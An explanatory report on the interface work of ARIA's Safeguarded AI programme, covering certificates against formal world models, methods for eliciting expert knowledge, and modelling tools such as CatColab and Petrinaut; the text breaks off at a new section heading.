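# Interfaces that help domain experts write formal world models in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

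## What did ARIA ask the interface teams to build?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK funding body created by an Act of Parliament. The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Its original purpose was to let AI systems run, or help people run, power grids, drug supply chains and similar systems under mathematical guarantees of safety. Such guarantees require an exact description of the system. The people who know these systems best are seldom trained in formal methods, the techniques for describing systems in mathematical logic and proving properties of them. One part of the programme, Technical Area 1.3 (TA1.3), therefore pays teams to build software that lets these domain experts write, check and revise the description.

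David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote the thesis that launched it, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He argued that ordinary safety testing is limited because evaluations sample a finite set of questions and red-teamers (skilled users who try to provoke unsafe outputs) find only what they think of trying. He wanted a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition of the environment in which an AI system will work. To provide it, he proposed a "gatekeeper", a set of AI components that help people build a mathematical model of that environment, search for proofs about how a second AI system will behave in it, and train that second system so that such proofs are easier to find.

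### World models, specifications and certificates

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave, precise enough to simulate and prove things about. It has a state space, which is the set of all conditions the system can be in, and a rule for how the system changes from one to another. A safety specification is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable, usually with a probability attached. A certificate is a mathematical object that a program can check to confirm that a system meets its specification, given the world model.

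Take a small power grid, with invented numbers. An AI controller decides each minute how much power every station supplies. The world model describes how demand, wind and the temperature of the lines change from one minute to the next, and how they respond to the controller. The specification is that, from any normal starting state, the probability of a line ever overheating is at most one in 100,000. The certificate could then be a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state x of the grid and satisfies three conditions:

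- V(x) ≤ 0.00001 in every normal starting state;
- V(x) ≥ 1 in every state where a line is overheating;
- E[V(x at the next minute) | x now] ≤ V(x now), so that V never rises on average when the controller acts in the world model.

A non-negative quantity that starts at 0.00001 and never rises on average has at most a 0.00001 chance of ever reaching 1, which is the bound in the specification. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale, and Dalrymple listed a related quantity among the certificates the programme might use. Finding V may be very hard, but checking the three conditions is much easier and doesn't depend on how V was found, so an untrusted AI system can do the search.

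The third condition, however, contains the world model. Suppose the engineer who wrote it forgot that lines shed less heat on hot, still days. The average in that condition then runs over modelled days that overstate how well the lines cool. The checker correctly passes the certificate, but the real lines may overheat far more often than the guarantee allows. ARIA's project page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a certificate as an argument that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification, so the physical grid enters the argument only through the model.

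Dalrymple concluded that if a model is to serve as the "root of trust" for a certified system, teams of people have to audit it, so its language has to be readable by humans as well as usable in proofs. Specifications carry the same risk. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA warned that formal verification removes bugs only relative to a specification, which may itself be incomplete. ARIA therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack the verified software.

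Dalrymple wanted the modelling side of the programme to produce a tool that "non-mathematician domain experts can use" to develop and refine models and specifications of their own systems, such as power grids, epidemics and research roadmaps. He also wanted models from different fields to connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the pattern of demand in a grid model.

### The call of February 2025

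ARIA invited bids to build that tool a year after the thesis first appeared. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), is dated 11 February 2025 and covers two areas. TA1.2, the "Backend", was to store models and specifications, track their versions and check proofs about them. TA1.3, then called "Human-Computer Interfaces", was to let people work with all of these. ARIA offered £14.2 million for the two areas combined, without publishing a split, and expected to fund three to six teams in total. Backend projects would last 27 months and interface projects 30. Work was planned to start in early June 2025, so the interface projects would finish around December 2027, just as the programme closes.

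The call gives six examples of what the interfaces should let people do:

- draw formal, explainable safety specifications out of diverse stakeholders;
- write world models and specifications interactively with AI assistants;
- audit, review and edit scientific and mathematical models, with domain experts named as the users;
- update models and specifications when a counterexample or shortfall turns up;
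- review proven guarantees and sample trajectories (simulated runs of the system), either as a quick sense-check or as thorough red-teaming;
- monitor a running system to see whether incoming data still fit the model.

In the grid example, the last of these might reveal the forgotten hot days after deployment, because measured line temperatures would drift from the predicted ones. The third and fifth might reveal the error earlier, if the engineer recognises that a simulated summer afternoon looks wrong.

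ARIA treated the list as incomplete and expected teams to discover the requirements by working closely with the other groups it funded. Teams would first build a toolkit, then show frequent prototypes. ARIA's one example of a toolkit component was an editor for string diagrams, in which boxes joined by wires stand for processes. It mainly sought software organisations with strong design skills. It ruled out safety work without formal quantitative guarantees and thin, single-industry products built on language models. All software had to be open source.

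ARIA would judge the success of TA1.3 by user reviews from "Creators", its word for the teams it funds, across the whole programme. They would rate the interfaces' relevance, usefulness and performance. This suits a project whose requirements nobody can write down in advance, and it gives the builders a reason to listen to users. But it measures satisfaction among colleagues, many of whom are mathematicians and computer scientists. ARIA set no target for how accurately a domain expert's finished model should match what the expert knows, or for how many errors a reviewer should find, so a tool could earn good reviews while its users approved faulty models.

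Each interface team had 12 months to identify, scope, design and test a small set of interfaces before a go/no-go decision. Teams that passed would build the remaining interfaces. ARIA reserved the right to redirect or close a project if it saw no viable way forward.

The decision was due around June 2026 under the planned timetable, but ARIA does not appear to have published the outcome. Two sources indirectly suggest that the work continued. In *Safeguarded AI*, a post of 18 May, Vilkinsons (2026), chief executive of the software company HASH, reported that HASH was leading TA1.3. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with the company published on 25 June, Vilkinsons discussed plans for the next year. Neither source mentions the decision or shows whether every interface team continued.

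### The changes of 2025 and 2026

When ARIA wrote the 2025 call, it assumed there would be two related pieces of work, neither of which now exists in the form it planned. One was a machine-learning area with £18 million for a single organisation. Among other things, that organisation would fine-tune AI systems to translate between human and formal language and to help scientists and engineers describe their systems. Users of the interfaces were supposed to work with these AI assistants.

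ARIA cancelled that area in November 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would "come online soon by default", and that he would more likely than not have selected no team. The programme would instead widen the toolkit's scope to include verifying software and hardware. The assistant behind a TA1.3 interface therefore has to be a general-purpose model, because no other part of the programme will supply a specialist system.

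The other related part of the programme was a second round of funding for applications in cyber-physical systems, where software acts on physical processes. ARIA had laid out both rounds in its August 2024 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The first, worth £5.4 million, paid teams to study what customers needed and to draft models by hand. Nine teams won funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In the second round, worth a little over £8 million, two to four teams would have used the programme's tools to build models faster and at larger scale.

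By May 2026 ARIA had dropped the second round and turned the applications area towards cybersecurity. First-round projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few. The move to cybersecurity reversed ARIA's position in 2024, when it set verified software aside because the AI community already regarded it as possible and valuable. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA gave three reasons for the change: AI had advanced faster than projected, the hope that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available had proved false, and the need for assured tools was most urgent in cybersecurity. By late November 2026 it was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. In early December the programme's funding page, also headed *Safeguarded AI*, listed no other open call.

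Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, gave two reasons for the new course. The first was again the pace of AI, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into tooling. The second was that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

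TA1.3 was renamed "Interaction Paradigms", and its aim changed too. In 2025 ARIA wanted interfaces to "help domain experts develop and refine formal world models". Ammann now defines success as a small human team being able to steer, audit and trust the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. Among the six capabilities she listed, authoring now covers research plans as well as models and specifications, and lets people and AI move between informal intent and formal text, or between text and diagrams. Elicitation, or drawing out what people know or want so that it can be written down and used, now extends to knowledge that is tacit, partial or spread over several parties. Auditing concentrates on the specifications and assumptions that a guarantee ultimately depends on, and software helps by identifying edge cases and hidden assumptions. Iteration and run-time monitoring have changed little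 since 2025.

The sixth capability, scalable oversight, is new. It means that people keep a grounded understanding of research that moves orders of magnitude faster than they are used to. The software would direct their attention to where it matters most and let them inspect where each choice came from. Ammann argues that once agents can produce proofs in bulk, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people should focus on those.

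Under the 2025 wording, a grid engineer or a biologist would write or edit a model with an assistant's help, whereas under the 2026 wording they are more likely to be given a large model written by agents and have to decide whether it is right. This requires less skill with notation, but it may well be harder in another way, because the engineer has to notice, for example, that hot days are missing from a model somebody else built. Ammann does not use the phrase "domain experts" in her account of TA1.3, although elsewhere in the thesis she names them as partners of AI agents in developing models.

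The original aim remains. Energy dispatch, epidemiology and drug supply chains are still on Ammann's list of possible applications, and she left open whether to hold another applications call in 2027. In June 2026 Vilkinsons still described HASH's task as helping domain experts turn what they know into formal models that they can simulate and test. But the tools have lost most of their intended users inside the programme. The second applications round would have put them in front of teams working on real physical systems, and those teams would have been among the reviewers who decide whether TA1.3 succeeded. ARIA had planned to fund the first-round projects only until the end of March 2026, about two months before the interface teams' review was due.

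## How can an expert's knowledge be drawn out for a formal model?

People who know a system well usually leave things out when they describe it. They skip what seems too obvious to mention, describe the normal case rather than the exceptions, and use words in senses the listener may not share. A colleague can often fill such gaps from context, but a formal model contains only what somebody put into it, so the gaps remain, as with the hot days forgotten in the power-line example.

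HASH ran into these problems in its work on drug supply chains. In the interview ARIA published in June 2026, Vilkinsons described processes that appear to have 10 steps but contain 50 steps, 20 branches and several escalation policies (rules for what to do when something goes wrong). Ciaran Morinan, HASH's chief technology officer, recalled that it could take a while to discover that two people meant completely different things by "model" or "specification". Company data did not supply the missing detail, because the records were often messy and lacked the decisions that shape how the system works.

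Asking experts more carefully does not always help, because some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it in practice but have not put it into words, and sometimes cannot. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested how much this matters in mathematics tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write a second guide from records of expert and novice tutors' replies to pupils. They then gave one of the two guides to each participant, none of whom had tutored mathematics before. Those who received GPT-4o's guide came closer to the experts' scores. GPT-4o also did the scoring, which is a weakness, although experienced tutors rated 40 replies as a check.

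It helps to watch experts at work as well as question them. *Expert Mind* (2026), a proposal for preserving knowledge in the energy sector, combines interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with sessions in which experts think aloud while they solve an operational problem. But observers mostly see routine work, and a safety model also has to cover rare situations.

### A grid model without its relays

The turbines and generators on a power grid spin in step with its frequency, which in Britain is 50 Hz. If a power station suddenly stops, the grid is short of some amount of power P, and the shortfall comes out of the energy of the spinning machines. Call that stored energy E at the normal frequency f0. At another frequency f it is E·(f/f0)², so close to f0 each hertz of frequency lost releases about 2E/f0 of energy. The frequency therefore begins to fall at this rate:

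f0·P/(2E)

With f0 = 50 Hz, P = 1.2 GW and E = 200 GW·s, the rate is 0.15 Hz per second. It applies to the first moments, before batteries and other reserves respond.

Now suppose that many small generators on local networks have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes faster than 0.125 Hz per second. The relays are meant to detect that a local network has been cut off from the main grid, but they also trip when the frequency of the whole grid falls this quickly. If they disconnect another 0.35 GW, P rises to 1.55 GW and the rate to about 0.19 Hz per second. A model without the relays would miss this second loss, even if its mathematics were correct. An engineer who is asked what happens when a power station fails could easily stop at the first calculation, because the relays belong to other companies and do nothing on most days.

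Something similar happened in Britain on 9 August 2019, as the grid's operator, ESO, described in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). After lightning struck a transmission line, the Hornsea wind farm cut its output by 737 MW and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station lost 244 MW. About 150 MW of small generators also disconnected, through relays that detect sudden shifts in the timing of the voltage. The frequency then fell fast enough for rate-of-change relays to disconnect roughly another 350 MW. The losses now totalled 1,481 MW, but ESO had been holding reserves for a loss of only 1,000 MW.

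The frequency stopped falling at 49.1 Hz, but then a gas turbine at Little Barford failed as well. At 48.8 Hz, an automatic scheme cut off 931 MW of demand to protect the rest of the system. About 1.1 million customers lost power for between 15 and 45 minutes.

By asking good questions, an interviewer could have learned enough to include the rate-of-change relays in a model beforehand. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver et al., 2021) reports that the limit of 0.125 Hz per second came from old relay settings, and that an industry programme was already raising it, in most cases to 1 Hz per second. It would have been harder to learn that some equipment would disconnect at 49 Hz. Several owners told ESO afterwards that theirs had done so, and ESO modelled the net effect as a further 200 MW of lost generation. ESO had neither expected this nor seen it before.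 An interviewer who spoke only to the control room would have missed it, because if anyone knew, it was the owners.

### Structure and numbers

The structure of a model is the set of things it contains and the ways they affect one another. Its numbers are the size or likelihood of each effect. In the grid example, the relays are part of the structure, while 0.125 Hz per second and 0.35 GW are numbers. Structure has to come first, because an engineer who is unsure about the 0.35 GW can give a range for it only if the model already includes the relays.

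Experts can agree on a model's structure and still be uncertain about its numbers. After the 2019 power cut, the local network companies reported that 462 MW of small generation had disconnected, but without confirmation from the generators they could not tell which type of relay was responsible. ESO estimated from simulations that the voltage relays would account for about 150 MW, and attributed about 350 MW to the rate-of-change relays. Its simulation of the whole event suggested that the two types together might have removed 580 MW rather than 500 MW. Current News' *Blackout investigation* reported that the regulator's investigation gave 350 to 430 MW for the rate-of-change relays. One reason for the spread is that the network companies lacked detailed monitoring of small generators, according to Networks.online's *What can we learn from August 9th?* A careful model would therefore use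 a range for these losses, even though the event has already happened.

One way is to ask the expert to judge concrete cases instead of stating general rules. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) works through a decision that depends on seven yes-or-no factors, which makes 128 possible cases. If the expert rejects a case, the method also rejects every case with fewer factors in its favour, and if the expert accepts one, it accepts every case with more. Four verdicts settled 83 of the 128 cases. This shortcut assumes that an extra favourable factor never turns a yes into a no, and experts tend to forget exceptions of that kind.

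### Interviews about past incidents

The critical decision method gets at exceptions by asking about one real event. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. As Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explained, experienced commanders rarely reported comparing options. They recognised a situation as typical and did what usually works. "How do you decide?" is a poor question for such people, because they may not remember deciding anything. The interview goes as follows:

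1. The interviewer and the expert pick an incident, preferably a recent one, that someone with less experience might have handled badly.
2. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions.
3. They build a timeline of events, cues and actions, often with a map.
4. The interviewer goes back to each point where the expert's understanding changed, and asks what the expert noticed, expected and wanted to achieve.
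5. At each point where another action was possible, the interviewer asks why the expert did not take it, what a novice might have done, and what would have happened otherwise.

In the last step, an interviewer might ask an engineer who was on duty on 9 August 2019, "What if the frequency had fallen half as fast?" To answer, the engineer would have to explain the role of the relays.

Klein and MacGregor reported uses of their method with firefighters, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and others. Paramedics, for example, supplied a list of cues for recognising heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appear, and the list became the basis of a training video. This is encouraging, but it is the developers' own account and it includes no comparison with ordinary interviews. Klein and MacGregor also admitted that the cues behind fast, recognition-based decisions were particularly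 hard to obtain.

The method shares two further weaknesses with the older critical incident technique on which Klein's group built it. Memories become distorted, and people may not report routine events, according to Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference site for designers. Klein and MacGregor found that people seemed to remember critical incidents well even after a year, but a vivid memory can still be wrong. A modeller can check the expert's account against logs where they exist, as they did for the 2019 power cut, but needs another source for the routine part of the model.

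### Probabilities from several experts

Once a model's structure is settled, a modeller who lacks data may have to ask experts for probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls this expert elicitation and says that human domain experts provide the most valid estimates but are scarce. Their estimates still need checking, because experiments that Klein and MacGregor reviewed show that people are poorly calibrated. The events they call 90% likely do not happen 90% of the time.

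Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, devised a method that measures this and corrects for it:

1. The analyst writes the target questions, such as how many megawatts of small generation would disconnect if the frequency fell at 0.15 Hz per second. The analyst adds perhaps ten "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not.
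2. For each question, every expert separately gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the true answer should fall below with probability 5%, 50% and 95%.
3. The analyst scores each expert on the seed questions, for calibration and for how narrow the ranges are.
4. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight, and an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst then averages the experts' answers to the target questions with these weights.

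An expert's three values divide the possible answers to each seed question into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The gap between these expected shares, p, and the observed shares, s, is I = Σ s·ln(s/p). For N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N·I. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

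Suppose one expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the ten true answers, which gives a score of about 0.68. Another expert's contain 2, 3, 3 and 2, so four of the ten answers lie outside ranges that should have held nine, and the score is about 0.10. The second expert gets much less weight unless their ranges are far narrower.

Early tests of Cooke's weights used the same seed questions that had set the weights, which biased the results in the method's favour. Later tests set the weights on some seed questions and checked them on the rest. In most of these, the weights did better than a simple average, though by a smaller margin than in the early tests. The method also needs seed questions that resemble the target questions, and such seed questions are hard to find for events that have never happened.

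The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) doesn't use them. Experts first write down their own judgements, then discuss the differences with a facilitator and agree on one distribution. This doesn't directly measure who is reliable, but the discussion may well expose a structural error, for instance when one engineer's estimate is much higher because only that engineer thought of the relays.

### Supply chains and infections

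SAILS, HASH's supply-chain project with the University of Oxford, has the largest published elicitation effort in Safeguarded AI. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 biopharmaceutical supply-chain professionals, then built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) lists some of these processes, including setting safety stock levels and responding when a shipment gets too hot or too cold. The second is an exception, so the team at least set out to model more than the normal case. HASH also brought in Leah Pickering, who knew the field's vocabulary from leading global planning processes at AstraZeneca.

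The Oxford researchers include a specialist in Petri nets, which are mathematically exact diagrams in which transitions move tokens between places. Process mining software can derive such diagrams from a company's records. This could supply the routine steps that incident interviews miss, while people describe the decisions that the records lack. HASH does not appear to have published its interview questions or any test of the finished models against cases not used to build them. The number of interviews alone, eighty, does not show how much the models still leave out.

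A workshop in January 2026 started from an existing model instead. Tim Hosgood, a mathematician at the Topos Institute, organised it with Nina Fefferman and Mary Lou Zeeman under the title "Formal scientific modeling: a case study in global health". Hosgood's slides from a March seminar, *Why build a categorical model?* (2026), rebuild a model of respiratory infection that Fefferman and Zeeman had published with colleagues. The original consists of six equations, a table of parameters and an informal diagram. Hosgood planned to redraw it as a formal diagram and explain it back, so that people could point at a particular part and say "this sounds wrong".

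The redrawing raised questions that the equations leave open. In the model, infected cells die, virus appears and interferons (proteins that hinder infection) appear, all at rates proportional to the number of infected cells. These could be one process, in which a dying cell releases both virus and interferons, or two processes, or three. Hosgood drew all three versions, and they lead to the same equations, so somebody who knows the biology has to choose between them. The choice would matter for a drug that keeps infected cells alive, because the drug would also stop the release of virus if there is only one process, but not if there are three.

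This is a good way to question an expert, because correcting a specific claim is easier than listing one's assumptions. It is also slow and error-prone. Hosgood admitted to drawing arrows between the wrong boxes, swapping parameter labels and creating a second substance by misspelling "interferon", and often made errors when turning the diagram back into equations. Software can catch some of these mistakes, and CatColab, a modelling tool from the Topos Institute, is one attempt to do so. However, the slides are a worked example by a specialist and do not measure how many wrong assumptions the exercise removes.

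### Language models as interviewers

HASH has also begun to automate the interview. In its program *Brunch*, whose public code repository dates from March 2026, a language model questions a user about a rough project idea. It goes through four stages (grounding, design, requirements and acceptance criteria) and produces a structured specification. This specification is a project plan, not a formal world model. HASH calls the program immature and does "not yet recommend using it."

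Other researchers have measured how well language models conduct interviews, mostly for software projects. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o conduct 33 interviews with people playing customers. The model drew out up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many mistakes as human interviewers.

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a harder test, gave much lower figures. It counted only requirements that the customer had left unstated. Each of its 101 cases begins with a vague request for a website, and a language model plays the customer, revealing each hidden requirement when the interviewer asks about it. The best of seven interviewing models uncovered 32% of these requirements, and GPT-5.2 only 13%. All seven asked far more questions to explore new topics than to clear up ambiguities. That is a bad sign for formal modelling, where two people may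 use "model" in different senses without noticing.

The interviewer does much better when it has a map of what to ask. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds this map from descriptions of other websites, as a tree of broad aspects, functions within each aspect, and details to settle for each function. After every answer, the system picks the most relevant open detail and drops branches that the customer has ruled out. On the same 101 cases, this method raised GPT-5.1's score from 13% to 69%, while the best set of written instructions without a map reached 52%. Six students who tried the system preferred it to the alternatives. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

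Evidence from ordinary conversation is more favourable but thin. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to be interviewed by text, by either a person or a small language model, about times they had needed help with their studies. In the 41 interviews analysed, the model asked more than twice as many questions and obtained about 65% more text. The study found no difference in how specific the answers were, but it was too small to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers had discarded four interviews from the first day, when the model malfunctioned.

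In none of these experiments did the interviewer question a domain expert to build a formal model. The simulated customers are the furthest from that situation, because their hidden requirements, unlike a grid engineer's tacit knowledge, already exist as written sentences that the right question is enough to elicit. The result with the map still suggests that a list of what tends to go unsaid in a field may matter more than the choice of language model. For drug supply chains, HASH's library of processes could be the start of such a list.

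## How do the funded tools let someone build a formal model?

Four groups are building software for writing world models. HASH leads TA1.3 and runs its own project, UHURA, which aims to give the whole programme a usable interface. Ink & Switch, an independent lab that studies collaborative software, is building a shared workspace called GAIOS with the University of Cambridge. Cyrus Omar's group at the University of Michigan develops Hazel, a programming environment. The Topos Institute, which does research in applied mathematics, develops CatColab. ARIA funds CatColab under TA1.2, the backend area, but the four groups work closely together. Ink & Switch's newsletter, *Tenfold*, describes them as one small sub-group and shows CatColab running inside Ink & Switch's software.

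People draw models in CatColab and in Petrinaut, HASH's editor, and write them as code in Hazel. Several people and AI agents would keep and edit the resulting models in GAIOS.

### A small epidemic as a Petri net

A Petri net of a simple epidemic needs three places (susceptible, infected and recovered), one token for each person, and two transitions that move the tokens:

- infection takes one token from susceptible and one from infected, and puts two into infected;
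- recovery takes one token from infected and puts one into recovered.

The user draws this and gives each transition a constant, here 0.003 for infection and 0.1 for recovery. Under the usual rule, called mass action, a transition's rate is its constant multiplied by the number of tokens in each place it draws from. Infections therefore occur at a rate of 0.003·S·I per day and recoveries at 0.1·I, where S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infected people. With S = 99 and I = 1, that gives 0.297 infections and 0.1 recoveries per day.

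The software can now derive equations from the picture. For each place, it adds up the tokens that every transition puts in and subtracts those that it takes out, each multiplied by the transition's rate:

- dS/dt = −0.003·S·I
- dI/dt = 2·(0.003·S·I) − 0.003·S·I − 0.1·I = 0.003·S·I − 0.1·I
- dR/dt = 0.1·I

At the start, the number of infected people grows by 0.197 a day. It keeps growing until S falls to about 33, where 0.003·S equals 0.1. By the end, about 94 of the 100 people have had the disease.

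The Topos Institute added Petri nets and this kind of simulation to CatColab in the release described in *CatColab v0.4* (2026). Two months later, it added a display of the derived equations, as *CatColab v0.5* (2026) describes. Users therefore no longer have to turn a diagram into equations by hand, a step where Hosgood often made mistakes with his infection diagram.

The same net can also be run as a random simulation that moves one person at a time. The first event has about a 25% chance (0.1/0.397) of being a recovery, which ends the outbreak with a single patient. Overall, about one outbreak in three dies out early, which the equations cannot show because they describe only a smooth average.

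A third analysis in CatColab ignores rates and checks which states the net can reach from its starting point. The epidemic model can reach 5,150 states, including one in which everybody has caught the disease, although the equations predict that about six people never catch it.

Users can also build larger models from existing ones. In the Topos Institute's example, the user imports a finished epidemic net, then adds a place for vaccinated people and a transition to it from the place for susceptible people. CatColab derives the new equations, so the user doesn't have to rewrite the old ones.

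### Petrinaut and richer nets

Petrinaut is an editor and simulator that runs in a web browser. It handles a richer kind of net, the stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net (SDCPN). Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom devised these nets at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by testing. HASH explained them in a September post on the ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), a site for the programme's working notes. An SDCPN adds four things to a plain net:

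- Tokens carry data, called their colour. A token for a batch of food might hold its expiry date, and a transition can have a condition, such as shipping only food with a year of shelf life left.
- Each transition waits for a random time before it happens, and the average wait can depend on the tokens' data.
- The data can change continuously while a token stays in one place, according to a differential equation.
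- That equation can include random noise, for example to represent changing weather.

HASH's main example is a supplier that keeps a customer's nitrogen tank filled. The tank holds 54 units, and its level falls as the customer draws nitrogen and as some boils off. In one version of the plain net, the supplier sends a tanker when the level falls to 15 units. In another, it sends one after every 8 units the customer draws. The second policy doesn't account for boil-off, so the tank can empty before the customer has drawn the 8 units that trigger the next order. No transition is then possible, and the customer's production never restarts. A user can find this mistake in the net before supplying any rates.

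Each extension lets the user answer a question they couldn't answer with the plain net. Adding random times and a second customer shows how sharing one tanker can cause a shortage. If the first customer's tank falls to 16 units just after the tanker has left for the other site, the next delivery may take about 19 hours, but 16 units last only about 17. Adding data to the tokens separates nitrogen tankers from oxygen tankers in the model, and switching one of three tankers to oxygen can end the oxygen shortages. Adding continuous change lets the user model the pressure in the tank. A fuller tank runs dry less often but vents more gas through its relief valve, so the supplier has to balance shortages against waste.

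The extra realism makes safety harder to prove. When a net has a finite number of states, software can list them all and prove that a dangerous one is unreachable. A pressure or a temperature can take infinitely many values, so this check doesn't directly apply to models that include them. HASH calls extending formal guarantees to these models an open research problem. This kind of proof is therefore unavailable for the version of the gas model that best matches the physics. Special simulation methods can still provide weaker evidence of safety by estimating the probability of very rare failures.

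The richer nets are also harder to read. In HASH's model of a truck fleet, each truck is a token with 19 pieces of data, and formulas not shown in the diagram determine how the brakes, engine and tyres wear out. A fleet manager could approve the boxes and arrows without seeing most of the assumptions. Vilkinsons, of HASH, told ARIA that the hard part of UHURA is finding the right level of abstraction, because different users need different amounts of detail. Morinan, also of HASH, wants non-technical people to be able to finish a task while specialists can still reach every setting.

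Petrinaut is open source, and anyone can open the gas, truck and other examples on a demonstration site. HASH has added an AI assistant that helps people to describe what they know and to understand models built by others. A public code repository for ARIA's programme lists further designs as in progress, including ways to elicit specifications, combine nets and compare two versions of a net.

There is little evidence of outside use. In its May 2026 post about its work for ARIA, HASH said it was developing and testing its tools with companies, and it has since mentioned pilots. In these accounts, HASH does not say that a supply-chain planner built a net in Petrinaut, or how accurate such a net was. HASH's staff may have done the modelling after interviewing the planners.

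### CatColab's logics and frames

Petrinaut offers one family of models, whereas a CatColab user first chooses what kind of model to write. Each kind has its own "logic", a small formal language suited to one sort of subject, according to the Topos Institute's *CatColab*. CatColab has logics for Petri nets, database schemas and causal loop diagrams. In a causal loop diagram, arrows marked plus or minus show whether a rise in one thing raises or lowers another. The logic limits what the user can write. In a Petri net, for example, the user cannot draw an arrow straight from susceptible to infected, because it has to pass through a transition.

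The user works in a notebook that mixes formal statements with ordinary text, and simulations and other analyses appear in a separate panel. The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) announced that models in every logic could be used as parts of larger models. The release also added undo, a full edit history, a logic for writing certain differential equations directly, and experimental support for importing nets from Petrinaut.

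The CatColab team uses "frame" to mean the concepts and rules within which someone writes a model. In *Changing the frame*, a September 2026 post on the ARIA SgAI Notebook, the team argues that most people work in frames that are too loose. A spreadsheet accepts almost anything in any cell, so its assumptions stay in its designer's head. General programming languages have a similar weakness, which teams of engineers make up for by talking to each other. People accept loose frames because a strict one can stop them from expressing what they mean.

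The team argues that language models make loose frames more dangerous. An experienced programmer may notice that a change conflicts with an earlier decision and reconsider, but a language model tends to take the easiest route and has no access to what the engineers have agreed among themselves. The team's solution is to use strict frames that are easy to change. Ordinary databases have strict schemas, but these are notoriously hard to change.

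### The airline example

The post illustrates the idea with a public sample of US airline itineraries, which has separate tables for tickets, markets and coupons. A ticket is a whole itinerary, a market is one direction of it, and a coupon is a single flight. A return trip from Boston to Seattle with a change in Chicago each way would have one ticket, two markets and four coupons.

A language model first writes a minimal schema that links each coupon to its market, each market to its ticket, and each coupon directly to its ticket. It then imports the data, and the type checker, an ordinary program, confirms that no link points to a missing row.

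Next, the user tightens the frame. Each coupon now has two routes to a ticket, and both should lead to the same one. In CatColab's notation, where the semicolon means "and then", the rule is:

MktID ; ItinID = ItinID

The left side of the equation follows a coupon to its market and then to that market's ticket, while the right side goes straight from the coupon to its ticket. The type checker tests the equation on every row, so it would catch a Chicago–Seattle coupon that belonged to one ticket directly and to another through its market. If the equation holds, the direct link is redundant. The user can delete that column and define the link through the market instead, which prevents future mismatches.

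Language models were good at proposing further rules, such as that every ticket has at least one market. Many of these rules held in the data, and the type checker identified the ones that didn't. However, a rule that holds in one sample may do so by coincidence, which the checker cannot detect. Someone who knows the airline business has to decide which rules future data must satisfy.

Finally, the user changes the schema. The original tables repeat each airport's city, state and country in many columns, so the user asks the language model to make airports a separate type of entity that the other tables refer to. The existing data must then be moved to the new schema, and in an ordinary database a programmer would write special code to do this. The CatColab team wants software to derive the move from the user's statement of how the old schema corresponds to the new one. The mathematics for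 this is about fifteen years old, but the team is still developing the tool.

CatColab's checks are also uneven. Matt Cuffaro, a developer at the Topos Institute, has been connecting CatColab to software that simulates physical processes such as heat flow. Cuffaro (2026) reported in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* that CatColab can store the equations for a model of these processes but does not yet type-check them, because the underlying theory is unfinished.

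CatColab is open source and free to try online. As of late November 2026, the latest release announced on the Topos Institute's blog was version 0.6. The institute's code repository, *CatColab*, warns users not to store anything critical or sensitive in the tool.

CatColab has the clearest sign of use outside the programme. In July 2025, people who had experienced homelessness in Saskatoon, Canada, spent up to two hours drawing causal loop diagrams of what drives homelessness. Osgood (2025), an epidemiology researcher who helped run the event, wrote in the discussion thread *Nathaniel Osgood* that he planned to enter the diagrams in CatColab and search them for feedback loops. Baez (2025) reports in *ACT for Public Health* that students in Osgood's lab had already built other diagrams in CatColab. But Osgood has published with CatColab's lead developer, and the researchers were going to operate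 the software in Saskatoon, not the people who drew the diagrams. The Topos Institute did not judge CatColab ready for serious conversations with experts from other fields until January 2026.

### Should people see the formal model at all?

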